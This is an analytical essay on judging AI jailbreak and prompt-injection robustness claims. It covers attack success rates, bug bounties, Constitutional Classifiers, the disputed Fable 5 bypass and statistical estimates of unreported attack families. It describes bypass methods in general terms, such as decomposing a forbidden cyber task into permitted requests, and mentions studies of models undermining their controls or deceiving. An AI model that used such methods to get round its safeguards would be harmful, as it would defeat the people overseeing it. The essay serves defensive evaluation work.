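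Anthropic publishes more results from adaptive attacks. VentureBeat describes a card in which an attacker that adapted in real time succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, before safeguards were applied. It contrasts this with another developer's score of 0.963 against known attacks in one setting. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the second product is safer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July 2026. This is probably the same test, but the 0%, unlike the 31.5%, may have been measured with safeguards.

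Anthropic's cards also include a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Its attacks come from outside Anthropic, but staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote a study of Gray Swan's public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). On the benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The attack success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. If every attempt had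 an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach 79% after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost everything, so an average over tasks hides variation much as an average over attack families does.

| Model | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections through a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
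| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect prompt injections | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks | 8.5% not refused |

Google has published less about Gemini 3. VentureBeat found that the launch materials describe stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a number. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but not prompt injection. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92% in the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5.

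## What does a bug bounty with no successful report show?

A bug bounty can end with no successful report because no attack of the required kind exists, because the participants didn't find one, because someone found one but didn't report it, or because someone reported one that didn't meet the criteria. Developers often cite the result as evidence that their defense is strong, but the total hours of testing, which they usually publish, don't show which explanation is correct.

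### What the hours can rule out

Suppose participants find attacks that deserve to win at a steady rate. Then

expected wins = hours × finds per hour × share reported × share accepted

If a bug bounty is expected to produce three successful reports, the chance that it produces none is 5% (e⁻³). Having no successful reports after 1,000 hours is therefore good evidence that the program yields fewer than about three per 1,000 hours, though no number of hours can show that the rate is zero. If participants report every attack they find and the developer accepts every report, they find less than one attack every 333 hours. If they report half their finds and the developer accepts a quarter of those reports, they could be finding one every 42 hours.

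It also matters how the hours are divided among participants. 1,000 hours could mean 200 people who spent five hours each or five people who spent 200 hours each. If an attack takes an expert 100 hours to develop, only the group of five has a realistic chance of finding it. To judge whether participants missed an attack, outsiders need to know how long each person was active, how skilled they were, how many attempts they made and what access they had. Automated tools, for example, make it much easier to try thousands of variations.

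Rejected reports are the easiest to check, because the developer already has them. If the developer published how many it rejected, why, and how far each attack got, outsiders could see whether the bounty's criteria explain why no report succeeded. Successful attacks that nobody reported are harder to detect. The developer can search the bounty's logs for harmful answers that nobody submitted, but someone who develops an attack elsewhere may leave nothing in those logs.

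### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are attack detectors trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a bounty on a prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak targeting ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

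The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants worked a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The published figure of "over 3,000" hours is therefore cautious. The lower bound averages eight hours per person invited, though some people surely did far more than others.

No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, and none contained more than six answers with about as much detail as that model's. Participants extracted some harmful information, so the bounty had no successful report only by the standard for universal jailbreaks.

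One report initially seemed to meet that standard. Sharma and colleagues found that an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the detector flagged an answer, so they didn't count the report as a defeat of the detector. That is reasonable in a study of detectors, but if a product had the same error, an attacker would get the answers even though the detector wasn't at fault.

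The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, but the bounty participants didn't test that version.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with Constitutional Classifiers in an online demonstration with eight levels. By Anthropic's estimate, people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. This shows that thousands of hours without a successful report are little guarantee that the next few thousand will also produce none. It doesn't prove that the bounty's participants missed an attack on the prototype, because the demonstration had different questions and participants.

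### The successor and its denominator

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer designs with eight questions. One reads each answer together with the request that produced it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. Another screens everything with a detector that needs little compute, then checks whatever is flagged with one that needs more. The final system adds probes that read the model's activations.

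| System | Attempts | Detail required | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | Half that of an unprotected model | 4 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | Half that of an unprotected model | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | Similar to an unprotected model | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | Similar to an unprotected model | 0 |

Testing of the final system took over 1,700 hours. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US security think tank, reports 198,000 attempts and notes that people still found jailbreaks that weren't universal. Going by the researchers' wording, the two results of zero also depend on a stricter requirement than the results of four and one.

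Finding no successes in 198,000 attempts is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in 695,000. The previous generation had four successes in 695,000 attempts, which corresponds to 1.14 in 198,000. At that rate, it would have had a chance of e⁻¹·¹⁴, or about 32%, of producing the same empty result. Cunningham and colleagues also count high-risk jailbreaks, which answer more than five of the eight questions. These fell from 19 per million attempts for the previous generation to 9 per million for the two-stage system, and the researchers report that the final system had the lowest rate. This is better evidence of progress than the zero, although the counts are small (13 and 5 for the first two rates).

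Bounty participants can miss an attack that exists, as they did with the two-stage system. They found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools. More attempts by the same participants might never have revealed them.

Experience with other models also makes it unlikely that no attack exists. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had managed to jailbreak every frontier system it tested, though the time needed on some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that a universal jailbreak exists, and thinks a bounty would miss it 32% of the time. After an empty result, the probability is

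0.9 × 0.32 ÷ (0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 74%

The observer should be less sure than before that somebody will find a successful attack, but should still expect it. If the attack is harder to find than was assumed for the 32% figure, the bounty should change the observer's mind even less.

### The launch claim for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with detectors meant to block help with cyberattacks. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, an external bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the details and defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once.

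| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
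| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

The public bounty, which accounts for the 1,000 hours, used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The two models had the same classifier but separate probes trained on the same data. The card gives the time as "on the order of 1,000 hours", which is less definite than the launch post. Anthropic inferred this figure from the number of attempts, and it works out to 36 seconds per attempt.

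The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it was too small to provide much evidence. The public bounty had two successes in 100,000 attempts. If a submission to the private bounty is comparable to one of those attempts, the same success rate would give 0.04 expected successes in 2,000 submissions, and a 96% chance of none. Even if Fable 5 were much easier to break, with ten times the public target's success rate, the private bounty would probably still have had no successes, with a 67% chance of that result.

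Anthropic also notes that participants couldn't use the programming interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and that they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the detector blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could return to earlier points, completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic doesn't think the 5% indicates a serious weakness, because it considers some of those tasks too simple.

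UK AISI's testers were skilled and had access to the final safeguards, but they had little time. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that the testers had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. AISI cautioned that its results came from a compressed test and didn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. So on the day of release, the best available evidence was that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that one group might be getting closer.

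The choice of criterion can also change how the result is reported. SC Media, a security news outlet, wrote that more than 1,000 hours had produced "a handful of successful jailbreaks". That description and Anthropic's statement are both defensible, because a jailbreak that works for a single task isn't universal.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards were meant to stop it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

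According to CNAS, the administration called the flaw a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. CNAS also says the government acted after Anthropic had not immediately fixed the flaw and disabled access. It recommends that the government set up a standing process to reproduce such reports and judge their severity.

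The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, which the company had trained the classifier specifically to stop. It would be the same if attackers had ten other techniques that always worked. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for other techniques or for reworded versions of this one. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences users whether or not it stops any attackers.

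Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It blocks many probably harmless requests to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones, and says the Amazon technique got past the block only for requests in that margin. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

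Those tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on harder problems. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris as saying that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find all of those flaws, the exercise can't show whether the technique would also give access to the abilities that only Fable 5 has.

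Moussouris objects to calling it a bypass. She says the researchers asked the model to repair code, then used a manual process with many steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. In her view, this is ordinary defensive work, and an AI developer couldn't block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison, a software developer, agrees and worries that officials will ban any model that can help secure code.

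Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it omits the methods and the number of attempts, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were.

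The Amazon report doesn't contradict the launch claim. A technique that unlocks one borderline behaviour isn't a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had already disclosed two narrow jailbreaks from the public bounty. But the lack of a successful bounty report was of little use for predicting the government's reaction to the Amazon report. The bounty wasn't designed to find that kind of result. Its tasks involved exploits, ransomware and breaking into systems, so a method for getting the model to find flaws in code would not have completed any of them.

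### 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

Four days after the suspension, the bounty operator 0DIN reported that it had run its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the first day and that eleven had worked (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The same catalogue had produced 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8.

0DIN has a commercial interest in this story. It pays people for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests models against them, and the post advertises both. That doesn't make the count wrong, and Hall credits Anthropic with a large improvement. The bigger problem is that Hall doesn't say what counts as a jailbreak that "worked". The post doesn't say which harmful requests were used, how detailed an answer had to be, or how many attempts were made. It also omits the size of the catalogue, so nobody can turn the eleven into a success rate.

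One of Anthropic's external testers tried 30 public jailbreaks with harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Both results could be correct, because 0DIN's catalogue includes jailbreaks that aren't public, and the eleven may have worked on subjects other than cybersecurity. Fable 5 also passes many flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester who didn't check which model answered could have counted an Opus 4.8 answer as a success against Fable 5.

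The decline from 130 to 11 may overstate the improvement, because a catalogue of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models favours newer models. Hall also says that the suspension cut the testing short and calls 11 a minimum, so the shorter test could explain part of the drop.

If the eleven jailbreaks work on dangerous requests, they show how a developer's bounty can receive no successful reports while someone else has working attacks. A finder who has sold a jailbreak to 0DIN has less reason to submit it to Anthropic's bounty. But the post doesn't call any of the eleven universal or say whether Anthropic already knew about them.

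Hall also attributes the export controls to a different jailbreak, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published days earlier, while Anthropic attributes them to the Amazon report. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a similar disagreement over criteria, in which Anthropic said a claimed jailbreak from shortly after the launch wasn't a real one.

### Fable models since June

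On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its next statement, in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, was that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. On Anthropic's severity scale, a critical jailbreak must be easy to discover as well as universal. The September statement therefore rules out less than the June one, because a universal jailbreak that took an expert months to develop might not count as critical.

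Other testers have broken Fable 5 on individual requests, mostly with adaptive attacks (*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, 2026). Those successes don't show that any one technique works across a whole field such as cybersecurity.

The card for Fable 5.1 shows how much can depend on the review of reports. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, but it reported eleven candidate breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that none had actually broken the safeguards. In one, the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permitted. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker model.

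A stricter reviewer might count those four, because the testers ended up with a working exploit and Fable 5.1 had written parts of it. Anthropic replies that the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic also expects that less capable models would do as well unaided, but the card reports no test of this. Even so, because Anthropic published the number of candidates and its reasons for rejecting them, readers can judge for themselves, which they couldn't do if it had said only that nobody succeeded.

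The rules had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In September, most of the use described in their report would have been permitted.

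## How can an evaluation account for unreported attacks?

Testers can use attacks that a defense wasn't trained on as stand-ins for unreported ones. To get them, they can leave known attacks out of training, wait for people to report new ones, and pay outsiders to search for more. Methods that ecologists use to estimate animal populations can then suggest how many attacks remain unreported. All of these approaches still require an assumption about people who keep their attacks secret.

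### An evaluation in four steps

Suppose a developer wants to test a detector trained on attacks reported up to the end of June. It starts by grouping the attacks into families by mechanism, ideally with two people classifying them separately, since the boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. The grouping shows which families have few examples in the training data. If three families account for 85% of the reports, an average over all reports mostly measures performance on those three. The grouping can't show which families are missing from the data.

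Next, the developer withholds each family in turn, retrains the detector without it, and tests the detector on it. Suppose the detector misses 8% of new attacks from families it trained on, an average of 35% from withheld families, and 69% from the withheld family it handles worst. For an attack with an unfamiliar mechanism, 35% is a better estimate of the miss rate than 8%, and 69% is a reasonable warning of how high the rate could be. The harmless prompts should also come from a new source, because false positives rose too when Fomin withheld whole datasets.

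*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test of this kind that covers only the jailbreak types with enough examples. Such a test leaves out families with only two or three known attacks, although these probably resemble unreported families more than role-play does. A developer could pool them into one withheld group. The developer should also set aside a few families until the design is final, because choosing between designs by their scores on withheld families makes those scores too optimistic. Even then, every withheld family is a reported one, and the pretraining data for the detector's language model may have included descriptions of it.

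The developer then freezes the detector and tests it on attacks that people first reported after June. Nobody at the company chose these attacks, and some may use a mechanism missing from its classification. But a report from August may describe an attack that people had used secretly since March, or a reworded jailbreak from 2023, so the developer should say how many of the later attacks belong to new families. If the attacks come from users who got past this detector, it will miss nearly all of them, because people rarely report failed attacks. Attacks reported against other products make a fairer test.

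Finally, people who did not build the defense try to break it with adaptive attacks. This is the only step that can uncover attacks nobody has reported, but a failed search is hard to interpret. Kaur compares how often the same procedure would succeed against a weak system and against a well-protected one. If a team would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of well-protected ones, then

(1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

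so a failure is nine times as likely against a well-protected system. To provide equally strong evidence, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer, if a weak system gives one in 1,000 prompts and a better system one in 2,000. If the team would also break 85% of well-protected systems, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely against one of them and tells the developer little.

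To estimate the first of these success rates, Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a model known to be capable of the harmful output. A developer could also leave a known weakness in a copy of its system and see whether the team finds it. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, a developer who reports them as 100 independent trials overstates the evidence.

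### Estimating new families from repeated reports

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet. For attack reports it would be

chance of a new family ≈ number of families reported exactly once ÷ number of reports

If 4 of 100 valid reports belong to families that appear exactly once, about 4% of future reports should come from new families. Any of the 100 reports could have arrived last. It would then have introduced a new family only if none of the other 99 belonged to the same family, which is true of four reports.

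Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer generates millions of inputs to try to crash other software. He treats each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that exactly one input had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After a day, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash it.

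A related formula by the ecologist Anne Chao estimates how many species exist in total:

estimated total = species found + (n − 1) ÷ n × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

Here n is the number of observations, f₁ the number of species seen once, and f₂ the number seen twice. If the 100 reports cover 12 families, four of them seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is 16 families. Böhme's data are a reason to treat such totals with caution. The formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 within a week. The estimate probably shifted partly because the fuzzer changes what it tries as it learns, as do people looking for jailbreaks.

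A hundred reports is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the Good-Turing estimate is off by at most 52 percentage points with 100 observations and 5 with 10,000. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller, but a count of four could easily have been one or eight.

Reporting programs can also distort the estimate. Many pay only for the first report of a flaw, so people have little reason to send repeats, and the developer may delete those that arrive. If the developer kept one report for each of the 12 families, every family would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. If 30 people submit copies of a jailbreak they saw on a forum, the extra reports lower the estimate. Dividing role-play into many small families raises it, because more families then appear only once.

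Most importantly, the 4% applies only to future reports from the same kinds of people under the same rules, just as Böhme notes that his figures hold only for inputs his fuzzer could generate. If the people who use an attack family never report it, that family adds nothing to either number in the formula, however often they use it. A developer who took 4% as the unreported share of real attempts could therefore make the range for the true success rate far too narrow.

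Nobody appears to have published a Good-Turing estimate for attack families. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes fairly close by using the method to estimate how often a deployed machine-learning system will face conditions for which it has too little data. But its examples use sensor data, so they don't involve people choosing what to disclose.

### Comparing what two teams find

Ecologists also estimate populations by capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. Two teams of attackers can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 attack families that get past a defense, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's families. If it also found two-thirds of all the families that work, then

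estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 families, which leaves five.

This calculation assumes that a family's being found by one team doesn't make it any likelier that the other will find it. Teams that have read the same papers and forum posts violate that assumption. In the next example, 60 families work against the defense, and both teams are much better at finding the 20 that are public:

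| Families (hypothetical) | Number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Not public | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The teams would report almost the same numbers as before, and the formula would again give about 30. The developer would think the teams had found five-sixths of the families when they had found about two-fifths. The estimate omits any family that neither team could have found, perhaps because it relies on a language nobody on either team speaks.

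The estimate can also be too high. If the developer tells one team to work on ciphers and the other on long conversations, they will find few of the same families. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in a count of citations in a text, where one method found citations by label and the other by name. Writers tend to use one form or the other, so the overlap was small and the estimated total too large. The paper adds that in wildlife studies, errors in genetic identification can make a recaptured animal look like a new one. Similarly, if the two teams described the same families differently and the developer recognised only five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 60.

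Capture-recapture has a long history in software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects serves as a catch. There seem to be no published applications to AI red-teaming. The nearest AI example is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. In its main study, the records were missing because of a simulated outage rather than deliberate deletion. A developer applying the method to attacks should pick teams with different backgrounds, keep them from sharing results, and have one person classify everything they find. If the teams still rely on the same public material, the result is more useful as a rough minimum than as a count.

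### What a robustness claim should report

Much of the information that outsiders need already exists when a developer finishes a test:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Their sources, the dates of the first reports, and the date when training data ended |
| Families | The classification, and the number of attacks and success rate for each family |
| Worst family | Its success rate, and whether the defense had trained on it |
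| Search effort | People, hours, attempts and separate campaigns, with the result of any positive control |
| Access | What the testers knew about the defense, which scores they could see, and whether they could automate attacks |
| False positives | The rate at the same threshold, on named sources of harmless prompts |
| Population | The attackers and uses that the figure is meant to describe |

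A fair summary might be that the hypothetical detector missed 8% of single-message English attacks from families reported before July and 69% of those from the worst withheld family, while flagging 0.5% of ordinary users' messages. The developer could add that the 8% figure applies to people who copy public attacks, and that there is no estimate for skilled attackers. A customer could act on this summary, though it is less impressive than "blocks 92% of attacks".

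Counts of successful attacks need a stated unit, such as prompts or answers. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of answers was harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the nine showed how strongly the results of similar prompts were related.

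That relation can matter a great deal, because benchmarks often contain many prompts built from the same template. A common approximation is

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 unrelated ones. If none of the 520 draws a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% for unrelated prompts but roughly 2% for these. Both limits apply only to prompts like those in the test.

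Search effort is harder to measure, but developers can estimate it. For the bounty on the Constitutional Classifiers prototype, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks with activity. They chose the block length that made the total best match the hours participants reported in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that people may overestimate their own hours, but readers can see how the estimate was made.

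Even if two developers publish all this, their figures may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing a success rate for one attempt with a success rate for the best of 50 has much the same problem.

### Widening the sample of reports

Better statistics can't make up for missing reports, so several researchers want to change the terms for reporting attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to accept jailbreak reports all year and for many kinds of harm. OpenAI's biology bounty is already continuous. That helps people who find an attack between rounds, but if the bounty still pays only for universal jailbreaks, it will mostly collect more of them. Widening the scope would probably improve the sample more than accepting reports all year.

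Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. People who find attacks could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. This should attract people who want credit, and outside researchers would learn which families of attacks exist. Another proposal is for developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Finders could then predict their payment better, but they would also aim for what the rubric rewards. A rubric meant to widen the sample would need to include some payment for a new mechanism, even if the first example produces nothing dangerous.

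Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most ambitious proposal is a third-party clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer, pay finders from a common fund, and publish statistics. The model is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse could keep repeated reports, classify them consistently, and track which attack families affect several developers. Good-Turing and capture-recapture estimates need this information. But they also want the clearinghouse to check who its users are, which could exclude the unaffiliated finders that bounty programs now turn away. Storing working jailbreaks in one place would also make the clearinghouse a target for theft.

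FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool in an early form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that three allow anonymous reports and that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The FLARE-AI form has six required questions, accepts any kind of AI flaw, allows anonymity, and produces one report for many recipients. Telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could otherwise take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The report can go to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and may arrange disclosure with the affected companies, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains.

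When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations. It makes reporting easier but offers no payment, so it is most likely to gain reports from people who were already willing to report. Reports would be more useful for evaluation if they stated how often an attack works, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends. This would help to separate reliable attacks from those that succeeded by chance.

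A developer could measure how such reforms change the mix of reported attacks by randomly assigning applicants to one of two sets of terms and comparing the attack families each group reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some attacks are missing from public tests because only the developer knows about them. Outside reviewers working inside the company could search rejected bounty reports, attacks covered by confidentiality agreements and logs of suspected abuse for attack families that the published figures leave out. They would still miss any attack the company doesn't know about.

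Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in such evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

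METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. That report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but if the company treated jailbreak data the same way, readers might learn METR's opinion of a safeguard without seeing results by attack family.

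Funding also limits independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in, or depend on, the companies they evaluate. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. One contract is unlikely to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, though Accenture may want further contracts.

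OpenAI chose four organisations, including METR, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Two of the projects have little to do with attacks by users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study by six people of whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research secured the right to say publicly what limited its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

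Critics told NPR that the access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. A search for unreported attacks needs employees' help because they can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

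### The risk of spreading working attacks

Every way of widening the sample also shows working attacks to more people. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) argues that this danger is greatest for attacks from academic research. It found that users' jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. If only academics produce new and complex jailbreaks, publishing one could give many people an attack they would never have found themselves.

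That evidence has its own selection problem, because it omits attackers who avoid the sampled services and communities. A jailbreak can also be new and effective without being complex. Still, the warning is reasonable for attacks that enable serious harm, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly before there is a fix.

An evaluation can leave out most of the dangerous detail. A developer can immediately publish the number of attacks, their dates and the success rate for each attack family, describe a new mechanism once the affected developers have had time to respond, and show the prompts only to vetted testers. However, this means fewer people can check the results, and the vetted testers may all overlook the same attacks. For attacks that produce only insults or mild rule-breaking, full publication seems worth the risk.

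A general description can still reveal an attack, since AI agents like those of Fang and colleagues can turn a jailbreak paper into working code. A delay protects only systems that someone will update. People who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version, so an attack on that version remains useful after the developer fixes the next one.
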